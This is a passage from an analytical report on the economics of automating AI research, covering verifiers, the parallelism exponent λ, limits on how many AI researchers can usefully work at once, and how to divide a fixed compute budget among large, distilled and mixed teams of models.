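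For some other problems, the solution is an object that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a graph with certain properties or a faster algorithm. A computer can often check it directly, but someone has to write a checking program for each problem. Epoch AI withdrew two problems from an earlier benchmark in July 2026 because their checkers might have missed correct solutions. Similarly, developers can check engineering work with a measurable target by timing a program or measuring a model's loss on new data, and an improvement is hard to fake if the measurement is sound. If the check is a training run, though, it may take far more compute than the attempt it checks.

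Most experimental science is further from this ideal. With the conventional 5 percent significance threshold, an experiment gives a positive result for one false hypothesis in twenty. If it also detects 80 percent of true hypotheses and a tenth of a model's hypotheses are true, 64 percent of its positive results are real. If only one in a hundred is true, 14 percent are real. Student models that propose more hypotheses of lower quality would therefore leave a laboratory with many results that fail to replicate, unless it repeats each experiment that gives a positive result, which takes more time and money.

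The verifier for a written argument is usually a person. In the second round of First Proof, which tests AI systems on mathematical problems with unpublished solutions, 30 experts graded 39 submissions from four systems by hand, with two or three referees assigned to each submission. They also judged novelty and exposition, which Lean can't do. Ten attempts per problem from each system would have meant ten times the reviewing.

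No verifier exists for choosing a worthwhile question. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote the mathematician Litt, who writes that he often finds it much harder to work out the statements of the crucial lemmas than to prove them. A student model can propose a thousand lemmas for very little money, and Lean can check each proof, but a mathematician still has to read the list to see if any of the lemmas matter.

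## How many AI researchers can usefully work at once

A research field has many open problems, so a developer with a million student instances can move some of them to other problems when further attempts at one would add little. How much this helps depends on how many workers the field can use at once.

### Duplicated work, waiting and coordination

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) contrasts research with manufacturing. A manufacturer that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods by running the same operation twice. A laboratory that runs the same project twice gains almost nothing from the second run, because two copies of a design are no more useful than one. Extra researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at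 the same time and combine the results.

Researchers can accidentally duplicate each other's work. Suppose a field has 100 promising directions and each worker picks one without knowing what the others picked. The table gives the average number of directions that get at least one worker.

| Workers | Each picks at random from all 100 | Each picks at random from the same 20 favorites | A shared list assigns directions |
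|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 10 |
| 100 | 63 | 20 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 20 | 100 |

If workers choose directions at random, increasing their number from 10 to 100 multiplies the directions covered by 6.6, but increasing it from 100 to 1,000 multiplies them by only 1.6. The duplicated effort isn't always wasted, because a second worker on the same direction may succeed where the first failed.

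Some steps also have to wait for others. If an improvement takes ten week-long experiments, each designed from the result of the last, it takes ten weeks no matter how many workers there are. *Infrathon* (2026), a benchmark on optimizing the software that runs AI models, gives an idea of how much this matters. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each worked on six tasks, either in one long run or in two or four short independent runs. The short runs together used the same GPU-hours as the long run, and only the best one counted. The long run won nine of the 12 comparisons, including all four on whole systems. On single mathematical operations, the best of four short runs did about as well as the long one. Claude did better with short runs on three tasks and Astra on none, so the value of a long run also depends on the model.

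Coordination is the third difficulty, because workers have to learn what the others found and agree on who does what. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports tests of four agents working in parallel on four tasks. Their average best score was 21 percent higher than a single agent's on a programming contest problem, but they did no better than a single agent at improving a program that trains a small language model. Agents that could communicate did 13 percent better than agents that could not on one task and slightly worse on another, and progress still flattened out. The teams did better when the agents periodically discarded their history and started again, which suggests that agents can duplicate each other's ideas and also get stuck on their own earlier ones.

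### The exponent λ in growth economics

The parallelism exponent λ combines these losses into one number. It comes from a model of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI research and write it as

pace of improvement = L<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>1 − β</sup>

Here L is the number of researchers and A is the level of technology, such as the efficiency of training algorithms. β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as technology advances. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2<sup>λ</sup>, which is 2 if λ is 1, about 1.7 if λ is 0.75 and about 1.4 if λ is 0.5. The value of λ also determines whether a population of student models produces more research than its teacher models.

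Economists have trouble estimating λ because history mostly shows its ratio to β. When growth is steady, the model gives

growth of technology = growth of researchers × λ ÷ β

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes that research effort has grown by 4 percent a year and productivity by 1.25 percent, which makes λ ÷ β about 0.31. It uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, but λ = 1 with β = 3.2 and λ = 0.5 with β = 1.6 give the same growth rate. A sudden tenfold increase in researchers would at first speed up progress by a factor of 10 if λ = 1, 5.6 if λ = 0.75 and 3.2 if λ = 0.5.

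Some questions can be answered with only the ratio λ ÷ β. For example, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses a model in which fully automated research on a fixed stock of chips keeps accelerating if λ ÷ β is greater than 1. Cunningham and colleagues put the ratio for AI algorithms at about 1, because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research resources both roughly triple each year. However, a developer comparing student models with their teachers needs to know λ itself, and a ratio of about 1 is consistent with almost any value of λ.

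Estimates of λ from human researchers may also be too low for AI. A field that hires ten times as many people has to hire less able ones, and the decline in talent looks like crowding in the data. Copies of a model all have the same ability, so by this argument λ for copies could be close to 1, at least for the first few.

The experiments with agents suggest a wide range for λ. If the contest score counted as research output, a 21 percent gain from four agents would imply a λ of about 0.14, and the language-model task would imply zero. These figures come from only four agents on one problem and from scores that may have little room to rise, so a whole field could easily have a higher λ. *AIRA_2* (2026) reports a formula that closely predicts research agents' performance from their number and running time. But the formula assumes diminishing returns, so its good fit is weaker evidence of crowding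 than it seems.

λ may also fall as the population grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a growing population of AI researchers would do the easily divided tasks first, leaving later workers with tasks that are harder to divide. A λ measured with a few hundred human researchers could then be too high for a million students, even if copies have an advantage at small numbers.

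### Trammell's ceiling

If λ is fixed, adding enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. With a λ of 0.5, a million times as many researchers would make six weeks of progress, at the original pace, in an hour. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI and one of Cunningham's co-authors, considers this implausible. His example is doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, build them and test them, probably over several rounds.

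He proposes that the usable research effort at any moment is set by either the supply of researchers and equipment or what he calls parallelization technology, whichever is smaller. Parallelization technology is the means of dividing, coordinating and combining their work. It includes accurate simulators, which let engineers test many changes at once, and programs that organize teams of agents. Improving this technology raises the ceiling it sets, and doing so is a research problem with its own limits.

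More chips would let a laboratory run more experiments at the same time, but they wouldn't shorten a chain of calculations in which each step needs the previous step's result. A laboratory also couldn't avoid the chain by trying everything at once. Trammell calculates that just storing every possible version of a 10-trillion-parameter model, even at one bit per parameter, would take a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe. Researchers therefore have to use what they have already learned to choose their experiments.

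Suppose that AI systems do all AI research, and that better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who then find still better algorithms. Standard models predict from past growth rates whether this loop keeps accelerating. Trammell adds the speed at which the ceiling rises, and distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the standard prediction holds.
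- If it improves more slowly than the supply but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates without limit, but later.
- If it improves only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

There is almost certainly some limit to how many AI researchers can usefully work at once. But Trammell does not estimate it, and he thinks a lack of researchers has usually held back progress more than a lack of ways to use them. The limit might be well above any number that a developer could run in the next few years.

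The limit on how many workers a field can use at once matters a great deal for distilled students, because distillation mainly adds workers. Suppose that limit is 100,000, and crowding causes no loss below it. Suppose also that ten students can run on the compute of one teacher, and that each does half as much work as the teacher.

| Teachers the developer can run | Students it can run instead | Students the field can use | Students' output relative to teachers' |
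|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 5 times |
| 50,000 | 500,000 | 100,000 | equal |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | half |

A developer that already has as many teachers as can usefully work at once loses by replacing them with students, however cheap the students are. Once it has that many, only better workers or better ways of dividing the work would help.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes a similar limit with a different cause. In its model, more efficient AI acts like population growth because it adds automated researchers. More capable AI raises the ceiling on what those researchers can add by reducing the share of tasks that only people can do. Distillation improves efficiency, so it adds researchers without raising the ceiling. But research approaches the ceiling only as the number of researchers grows, and greater capability doesn't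 increase that number. Distilled models would therefore be most useful to a laboratory that has a very capable model but too little compute to run many copies of it.

### An experiment to find the ceiling

Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Researchers could see when extra agents start repeating each other's work, and whether better coordination tools delay that point. The fixed period matters because improvements get harder to find over time, and that slowdown could otherwise be mistaken for crowding.

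NanoGPT suits this experiment because people already compete to train such a model to a set loss as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. The competition's record history is public, and METR (2026) counted four recent records credited to AI agents as of April. In a July post, METR (2026) very roughly estimated that each further 1 percent improvement costs \$2,500 in human labor. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 autonomous runs by 18 models on a version of the problem, but it compares models rather than numbers of agents. Running the same comparison with different numbers of students and teachers would measure both q and λ on one research task.

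Existing results on small language models suggest that organization matters. Four parallel agents brought no gain on one task, but *AutoScientists* (2026) reports progress by agents that organized themselves into three teams, working on the model's architecture, optimizer and training schedule. The teams ran five-minute training experiments in parallel and found seven improvements in different parts of the program, although one was a new measurement of the starting point.

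### Whether copies are identical workers

Copies of one model start with the same parameters and differ only in their instructions, what they have read, and the randomness in their output. *Athanor* (2026) cites earlier work showing that agents with the same model, harness and context behave alike. A thousand such agents might all favor the same 20 out of 100 research directions, and adding more would leave the other 80 unexplored.

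Distillation can also make different models more alike. In April 2026, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Look the Same*, compared how 18 models from eight companies used tools in customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company. They scored each model's similarity to Claude Sonnet 4.5 on three habits:

- which optional tools it used, leaving out tools that every successful model needed
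- whether it checked before and after making a change, and retried after an error
- how it fed the output of one tool into the next

Models might be similar because one learned from another or because both found the same sensible approach. To test this under controlled conditions, Yang and colleagues tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 recordings of Claude's work. Its similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek R1, which had no part in the training, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. The score rose most for how it passed outputs between tools, from 0.73 to 0.99. Agreement on optional tools rose only from 0.55 to 0.60.

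A student does pick up its teacher's habits, so a team that mixes students and teachers probably has less variety than its number of models suggests. But Yang and colleagues tested only one student, on customer service, so they couldn't compare students of the same teacher. They also warn that distilled models fail in the same way as each other, but their results only partly support this. Kimi-K2 was the non-Anthropic model most similar to Claude. On tasks that both models got wrong, it was closer to Claude than to GPT-5 on two of the habits, but agreed slightly more with GPT-5 on optional tools.

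Similarity among agents has advantages too. Trammell points out that new instances can start with the same context and share code and experiment logs, without needing years of education. He expects a large one-time jump in how many workers can cooperate when machines replace people. *Athanor* also cites a finding that identical agents with a shared workspace outperform independent ones if a verifier identifies whose progress to build on. If agents share a list of who is doing what, their tendency to make the same choices matters less.

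Assigning research directions only helps with directions someone has thought of. Trammell calls the lack of variety a severe limitation today. He suggests that one Einstein working with one Bohr might have made faster progress in quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein. He expects developers will eventually be able to make a team of AI researchers more varied than a human team, because neural networks are easier to change than brains.

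Small models have an advantage here because making many different ones takes little compute. In the earlier example, tuning an existing 10-billion-parameter model on a teacher's text took about 2.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. A developer could make a hundred different students, with different teachers or fields, with 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, less than three days of its research compute. The customer service experiment doesn't show whether these students would have different ideas or only different habits.

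### Agents and experiments on the same chips

AI researchers compete with their own experiments for compute. When an experiment is a training run, the researcher that proposed it may have used only a tiny fraction as much compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10 percent of its research and development compute for final training runs and 90 percent for experiments. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, which means it started at 1 percent or less. Cunningham and colleagues found no published figure for its current size.

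Agents that use less compute leave more for experiments. If agents use 40 percent of a laboratory's research compute and experiments use 60 percent, replacing each agent with a distilled model that needs a tenth as much compute would leave 96 percent for experiments, 1.6 times as much as before. If agents use only 5 percent, the same replacement would increase the compute for experiments by less than 5 percent, and even agents that used no compute would add little more.

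*optimize_anything* (2026) gives costs for a small-scale version of this problem. Its system has a language model propose changes to a piece of text, such as a program or a set of instructions, and an evaluator test each proposal. In one experiment on visual puzzles, the proposing model cost \$0.70 and the tests cost \$144. The paper also compares GPT-5.1 with the cheaper GPT-5-nano as the proposing model on two tasks:

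| Task | Starting score | With GPT-5.1 | With GPT-5-nano | Total cost, GPT-5.1 | Total cost, GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 46.7% | 60.0% | 50.0% | \$6.44 | \$3.71 |
| Packing circles | 0.98 | 2.636 | 2.512 | \$6.00 | \$0.50 |

If improvement over the starting score counts as output, GPT-5-nano has a q of 0.25 and an r of 1.7 in mathematics, and a q of 0.93 and an r of 12 at packing circles. At λ = 0.5 it loses clearly at mathematics and wins clearly at packing circles. The mathematics result is uncertain because, on a 30-question test, these scores would mean one extra correct answer for GPT-5-nano and four for the model it is compared with. The circle result overstates the small model's usefulness to a laboratory that wants a new record, since only the last small stretch of improvement would count.

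Physical experiments can also compete for equipment. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each coding agent had its own robot to test ideas for training robots, and adding more agents, each with a robot, greatly reduced the time needed to find a method that worked. The time saved would probably have been much smaller if the agents had shared a single robot.

### Anthropic's thirty thousand agents

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents run at once on its main internal platform. It also estimated, using its own models, that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development. But in a system card published with a model that month, the company said it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

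Cunningham and colleagues reached a compatible result from older figures. Anthropic staff had reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. That works out to about 9 percent for each of the 16 points Claude had gained on Epoch's capability index. The researchers roughly calculate that productivity would have to rise about 15 percent per point for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They think the gain per point is increasing.

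Anthropic's two reports don't establish the value of λ, because a speedup of less than double is consistent with both low and high values. If a laboratory had 3,000 human researchers and added 30,000 agents as good as they were, such a speedup would put λ below about 0.3. But if each agent did a fiftieth of a person's work, the agents would add only 20 percent to the workforce, and a pace well short of double would be expected even if λ were 1. A shortage of chips for the agents' experiments, or of people to review their results, could also explain the pace.

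Whether students would help depends on which of these explanations is right. They could speed up Anthropic's research if it has too few agents, but if its agents already wait for experiments or reviewers, students would help only by freeing compute. The two reports describe Claude agents in total and don't compare large models with small ones, so they can't be used to estimate q for a smaller model. To estimate it, a laboratory would have to give the same projects and equal compute to a team of students and a team of teachers.

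## Dividing a fixed compute budget among large, small and mixed teams

A laboratory comparing a team of student models with a team of teacher models on equal compute could add a third team, in which a large model plans and checks the work and small models carry out the steps. The mixed team saves less compute than the student team, but its small models don't have to choose a direction or judge results, which are probably the parts of research they do worst.

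### One budget, three teams

In the earlier example, a research budget of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP a day runs 100,000 instances of a model with 200 billion active parameters. If a small model needs a fifth of the compute (r = 5), the same budget runs 500,000 small instances. By the test for a winning population, an all-small team then beats an all-large one if q is above 0.2 (for λ = 1) or above about 0.45 (for λ = 0.5).

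For the mixed team, let 1 be the compute the large model would use to do a whole task alone. Suppose that 20 percent of the work needs the large model and that the small model can do the other 80 percent just as well. The cost of a task is then

0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 5 = 0.36

and the same budget gets through 1 ÷ 0.36, or 2.8, times as many tasks. If the large model also has to check the small model's work, and this takes another 0.1, the cost is 0.46 and the gain falls to 2.2 times.

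The table shows how many instances each team could run. A task here is the work one large instance does in a day, and λ is 1.

| Team | Large instances | Small instances | Tasks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All large | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| All small | 0 | 500,000 | 500,000 × q |
| Mixed, no checking | 56,000 | 222,000 | 278,000 |
| Mixed, with checking | 65,000 | 174,000 | 217,000 |

In the mixed team with checking, the small model does 80 percent of the work, but the large model still uses 65 percent of the compute. Reducing the small model's compute use therefore helps less and less. Even if the small model used no compute, the large model's share of the work would still take 0.2 units per task, which keeps the gain below 5 without checking and below 3.4 with it. Amdahl's law applies again here, with the large model's share as the part that doesn't get faster.

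In the test, the mixed team with checking is equivalent to a population of students with a q of 1 and an r of 2.2. Its advantage over the all-large team is 2.2<sup>λ</sup>, or about 1.5 if λ is 0.5. The all-small team beats the mixed team only if q is above 0.43 at λ = 1, or 0.66 at λ = 0.5. The 4-billion-parameter student in the distillation experiments had a q of 0.91 on familiar mathematics problems and 0.66 on hard unfamiliar ones.

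### Changing one assumption at a time

The next table starts from a student with a q of 0.3 and changes one number in each row. Output is relative to that of the all-large team, which is always 1.

| Change | All small | Mixed | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (r = 5, λ = 1, large model's share 0.2, checking 0.1) | 1.5 | 2.2 | Mixed |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.5 | Mixed |
| q = 0 | 0 | 2.2 | Mixed |
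| q = 0.6 | 3.0 | 2.2 | All small |
| r = 2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | Mixed |
| r = 20 | 6.0 | 2.9 | All small |
| Large model's share 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | All small, barely |
| Checking costs 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.3 | All small |
| Small model gets half its steps right and repeats the others | 1.5 | 1.4 | All small, barely |

Whether the all-small team wins depends on the retained share q, because the team's output is proportional to q. In the experiments on distilled models, q ranged from nearly zero to nearly 1, depending on the task. The r = 20 row is too favorable to small models, because a further fourfold cut in compute would normally lower q. Even so, the all-small team would need a q of only about 0.15 to match the mixed team.

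The mixed team's output is less sensitive, and it beats the all-large team in every row. The mixed team's main weakness is that it relies on the small model being able to do its steps. Each failed step wastes the compute used to attempt and check it. Attempting and checking every step once takes 0.26 of compute per task, compared with 0.8 for doing the same steps with the large model. So if the small model gets fewer than about a third of its steps right, the laboratory would do better to use the large model for everything.

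Mistakes the checker misses are worse than mistakes it catches. Suppose a project has ten delegated steps, the small model gets each step right half the time, and the checker passes a tenth of the wrong ones. About 91 percent of the accepted steps are right, but only 39 percent of projects have no wrong steps. If the small model is right 90 percent of the time, the share of projects with no wrong steps rises to about 90 percent. A large model isn't necessarily a good checker. In the command-line experiment, a large model did worse when it chose among 32 attempts by a small model than when it made a single attempt itself.

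### Mixed teams that developers have built

AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's coding agent for scientific and algorithmic discovery, is the best-known system that combines a fast model with a strong one. A user supplies a program to improve and a function that scores it. The system prompts a language model with earlier programs and their scores, the model proposes changes, and the function scores the result. The system stores good programs in a database for use in later prompts. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the cheaper model, makes many proposals quickly, and Gemini 2.0 Pro makes fewer, better ones. The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best known general method had needed 49 since 1969.

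The *AlphaEvolve* white paper reports an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to measure its contribution. In the search for faster matrix multiplication, a version with only a small model did worse than the full system as both used up their compute budgets, averaged over three runs. Using a better model for some of the work therefore helped, but the ablation can't show whether the mixture beats an all-large team because no version used only the large model, Gemini 2.0 Pro.

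In this system, Gemini Pro and the smaller model only propose changes, and a program checks them, so the developer can choose how much of the proposing the large model does. The best choice depends on how much compute the checks use. Novikov and colleagues allow about 100 compute-hours to evaluate a single candidate. When checks use that much, a smaller proposer saves almost none of the compute budget, and the laboratory should probably use the best model it has.

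Circle packing is the opposite case, because a computer can check a packing almost instantly. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, tested several models on a packing problem where AlphaEvolve had reported a best score of 2.93794. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o4-mini all beat that score within the default budget. The much smaller gpt-oss-20b fell short at first but reached 2.93957 after 50 more rounds. That is only 0.06 percent better than AlphaEvolve, and it is the best of three runs. Still, the small model caught up with AlphaEvolve's mixed team by running for longer, as expected when checks are fast and exact.

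A large model can also act as an adviser. In *AlgoEvolve* (2026), which searches for programs that trade financial assets, Gemini Flash writes the trading strategies and Gemini Pro, in a slower outer loop, rewrites Flash's instructions. Flash writes all the strategies in the ablation, so the gains in its last stage come from better instructions rather than a better model. The ablation doesn't show whether Pro would have found better strategies itself. Advising can take very little compute. If the large model does 2 percent of the work and a program does the checking, then at r = 5 each task uses 0.02 + 0.98 ÷ 5, or 0.216, of the compute the large model would need alone, and a fixed budget covers 4.6 times as many tasks. But the small model then has to do nearly all the work, including steps that a planner might have kept for itself. The notes that Claude Opus wrote for Haiku helped on only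 two of four tasks.

### Anthropic's team of searchers

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a team much closer to the one in the calculation. A lead agent breaks a question into parts and gives each to a subagent, which searches the web and sends back a summary. The lead then decides whether more searches are needed. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, the team scored 90.2 percent higher than a single Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal tests. When asked for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team found them by dividing up the companies, while the single agent ran its searches one after another and failed.

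The two sides used different amounts of compute, however. Anthropic found that a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a team about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may have come from processing nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent.

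Whether the mixed team gets more from its compute than a single agent depends on the lead's share of the tokens. As a rough calculation, suppose a Sonnet token takes a fifth of the compute of an Opus token. If the lead uses a fifth of the team's tokens, the team uses 15 × 0.36 = 5.4 units of compute against the single agent's 4, which is 35 percent more compute for a score 90 percent higher. If the lead uses half of the tokens, the team uses 9 units, more than twice the single agent's compute, and scores lower per unit. Anthropic doesn't report the lead's share. A fairer comparison would also include an all-Opus team, or several Opus agents working separately, with the same total compute.

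The post also reports that upgrading from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did, which is some evidence against replacing quality with quantity. Delegation also took more work from the lead model than Anthropic expected. When the lead gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent researched the 2021 car chip crisis while two others both researched 2025 supply chains. Anthropic fixed this by having the lead give each subagent a goal, an output format, suggested sources and boundaries. Writing those instructions also uses tokens, so a laboratory that estimates the large model's share of the compute budget from planning alone will set it too low.

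In June 2025, Anthropic said that such teams suit questions that divide into independent parts. It warned that most coding tasks divide less well than research does, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time. Models have improved a great deal since then.

### Routing each task to a model

A router sends whole tasks, rather than individual steps, to different models, usually choosing the cheapest one that seems likely to succeed. If it sends 80 percent of tasks to a model with r = 5, the arithmetic is the same as for a mixed team without checking, provided it sends the right 80 percent. Small models are poor at recognizing the tasks they will fail, as the command-line experiment showed, so something other than the small model should do the routing.

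*Competing at Every Price Point with Agentic Evolution* (2026) automates the choice of how to divide a budget between large and small models. Its system, RoboPhD, evolves agents that can call any model from a given set. On one benchmark, an agent combining GPT-5.4 with the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini scored 0.751, while a simple agent running only GPT-5 scored 0.780 at three times the cost. A cheaper combination of the same two models scored 0.737, while GPT-5-Mini alone scored 0.710 and cost 50% more.

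If the GPT-5 agent is the teacher, the first combination has a q of 0.96 and an r of 3, so it wins at any λ above about 0.03. But GPT-5.4 is newer than GPT-5, so some of the saving probably comes from general progress rather than from mixing models. The right comparison would be an agent that used GPT-5.4 for everything.

### Effort per task

A developer can also use less compute per task by having the same model reason less. Most current models have an effort setting that controls how much reasoning they write before answering. With a fixed compute budget, a higher setting means fewer tasks, so choosing the setting is the same problem as choosing the model's size.

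*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives the numbers for a small model, Qwen-4B, with its reasoning switched on and off.

| Reasoning | Accuracy | Average tokens | Correct answers per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 77.1% | 8,728 | 88 |
| Off | 53.0% | 1,943 | 273 |

With reasoning off, the model is equivalent to a student with a q of 0.69 and an r of 4.5. It gets about three times as many answers right for the same tokens as it does with reasoning on. This advantage falls to 1.5 times at λ = 0.5, and the two settings are equal at λ = 0.25. Turning reasoning off is better when the laboratory has more problems than it has compute for, while leaving it on is better when there are only a few problems and they all matter.

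The laboratory can run the model on every problem with reasoning off, then have a verifier send the failures back for a second try with reasoning on. This uses an average of 1,943 + 0.47 × 8,728, or about 6,000, tokens per problem, which is 31 percent less than using reasoning on every problem. The accuracy is at least 77.1 percent, because every problem that reasoning would have solved is solved on one of the two tries. The result is a mixed team made from one model, and it depends on the verifier as other mixed teams do.

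The effort a task needs varies a lot, even within one kind of work. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) tested an agent on five coding tasks at low, high and maximum effort, with eleven versions of the instructions for each task. On four of the tasks the agent nearly always succeeded at every effort level, except when it had only the original bug report for a task in the astronomy library Astropy. With that report, it fixed the bug 47 percent of the time at low effort and 99 percent at high or maximum effort. With the other ten versions, which were more structured, it succeeded 99.6 percent of the time overall. A clear description helped as much as extra thinking on this task, which suggests that a large model could write the description once and let cheap, low-effort instances do the work. But five tasks is a very small sample, and on the fifth the agent sometimes failed with every set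 of instructions.

When a model's reasoning effort is already high, raising it further can improve accuracy very little. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 gained only a little accuracy on the science questions of GPQA Diamond from one setting above high effort. Reasoning's share of the cost of the model's generated tokens rose from 76.7 to 85.5 percent. If the answers stayed the same length, the higher setting cost about 1.6 times as much.

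Models don't always allocate effort well. Anthropic's early lead agents sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question. Anthropic added rules to their instructions: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for finding a fact, 2 to 4 subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than 10 subagents for complex research.

### Fewer copies of a better worker

The same trade-off affects forecasts of how many AI researchers there will be. Finnveden and others assumed in their estimates that a model capable of research would take little compute to run on the hardware that trained it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, questioned this in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, a post written when OpenAI's o3 was new. If models first match top human experts by using enormous amounts of inference compute on each task, there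 will be few of them at first.

He illustrated this with a rough calculation. Suppose that in about three years a developer has \$15 million worth of compute an hour, that a top expert costs \$300 an hour, and that an AI of equal ability costs ten times as much. An AI can also work about four hours for every hour a person works. That gives

15,000,000 ÷ 300 ÷ 10 × 4 = 20,000 human equivalents

compared with tens or hundreds of millions in earlier estimates. At an efficiency gain of 50 times a year, it would take another year to reach a million.

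Greenblatt then added the qualification that a developer able to run some AIs at the level of top experts might do better to run few or none of them that way, and instead spend less compute on each task and complete more tasks. This depends on how quickly the returns to extra inference compute diminish. One commenter supposed that the expert-level AI costs ten times as much as a person and a much weaker one costs a hundredth as much as a person, and asked which tasks would benefit from many moderately good workers. The expert-level AI would then cost 1,000 times as much as the weaker one. By the test for a winning population, the weaker AI needs a q above 0.001 if λ is 1, above 0.03 if λ is 0.5 and above 0.18 if λ is 0.25. These thresholds are low, but an AI that can't do a necessary step of the task would not meet any of them.

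So far, AI systems haven't been as expensive as in Greenblatt's example. A post on Redwood Research's blog estimates that current frontier models cost roughly 3 percent as much as a person on tasks at their 50 percent time horizon, the length of task they complete half the time, and that this share hasn't risen as models improved. The cost per task has gone up because the tasks got longer. But half of those attempts fail, so a laboratory that needs reliable work would use more compute.

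Ord (2025) notes in the GovAI technical report *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that if each task needs 100 times as much inference compute, the same chips can serve only a hundredth as many copies of the model. A laboratory could instead run the same number of copies at a hundredth of the speed, but it would get no more work done each day.

Ord also points out that a developer can adjust inference compute to the task, using 1,000 times as much on a hard mathematics problem as on a simple question. A model made ten times larger by more pretraining uses ten times as much compute on every task, including the ones that didn't need a larger model. On this view, a laboratory with only one model can still have something like a team of large and small workers by varying how much compute each one uses. A distilled student still has an advantage on the smallest jobs, because it can use less compute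 than the larger model needs for even a short answer.

### Price per token and price per task

All of these comparisons depend on r, and the easiest way to estimate r is to divide one model's price per token by another's. The result is often wrong, even after allowing for profit margins. What a laboratory needs is the ratio of costs for the same task:

r = (teacher's price per token × teacher's tokens per task) ÷ (student's price per token × student's tokens per task)

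Suppose a student's tokens cost a tenth as much as the teacher's, but it writes 4.5 times as many because it reasons for longer. Its r is then 2.2 rather than 10. At λ = 0.5, it is worth using only if it keeps at least 67 percent of the teacher's output, compared with 32 percent if we considered token prices alone.

Models differ widely in how many tokens they use. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared models on 500 real software problems and found that some consistently used more tokens than others, both on problems that every model solved and on problems that none did. These models used even more tokens when they failed. A token count measured on easy tasks may therefore understate how many tokens such a model will use in research, where failure is common.

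Reasoning hidden from the user also adds to a model's cost. *Switchcraft* (2026) describes a router that uses each model's measured cost per request instead of its list price. Ranking the models by measured cost gave mostly the same order as ranking them by list price, but the two cheapest swapped places. Qwen-3.5-9B had the same input price as GPT-5-nano and a lower output price, yet it cost 29 percent more per request. Hidden reasoning made GPT-5-nano cost much more than its very low list price suggested.

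Tokens also differ in price. In the Astropy experiment and the four tasks run alongside it, about 90 percent of the tokens at low effort were text the model had already processed and the provider had stored. Such text costs much less than new text. Tokens the model wrote made up 3.6 percent of the total but 54 percent of the bill. A student model that rereads a lot but writes little could therefore cost far less than you would expect from its token count.

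Prices can also change when the compute doesn't. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that reasoning models went from 83 times the price of ordinary models to about half within two quarters, which it attributes to competition from DeepSeek-R1. An r calculated from those prices would have changed more than 100-fold, although neither kind of model can have become that much cheaper to run in that time.

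*TimeMachine-bench* (2026), which tests models on updating software to work with newer versions of its dependencies, shows that the ranking of models depends heavily on whether the budget is set in tokens or in money. With equal tokens, the ranking was much the same as the ranking by ability. But when each model had 10 cents per task, the open models Qwen3-Coder-480B and Qwen3-235B succeeded about 90 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 less than 20 percent. Claude's price includes a margin that a laboratory running its own model wouldn't pay, so the gap in compute is probably smaller.

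### How fast the cost ratio changes

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured price per task from April 2024 to November 2025 by multiplying the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged for them. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. But the price of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the best models got larger and reasoned for longer. Token prices generally fell, so a forecast based only on them would have missed this rise.

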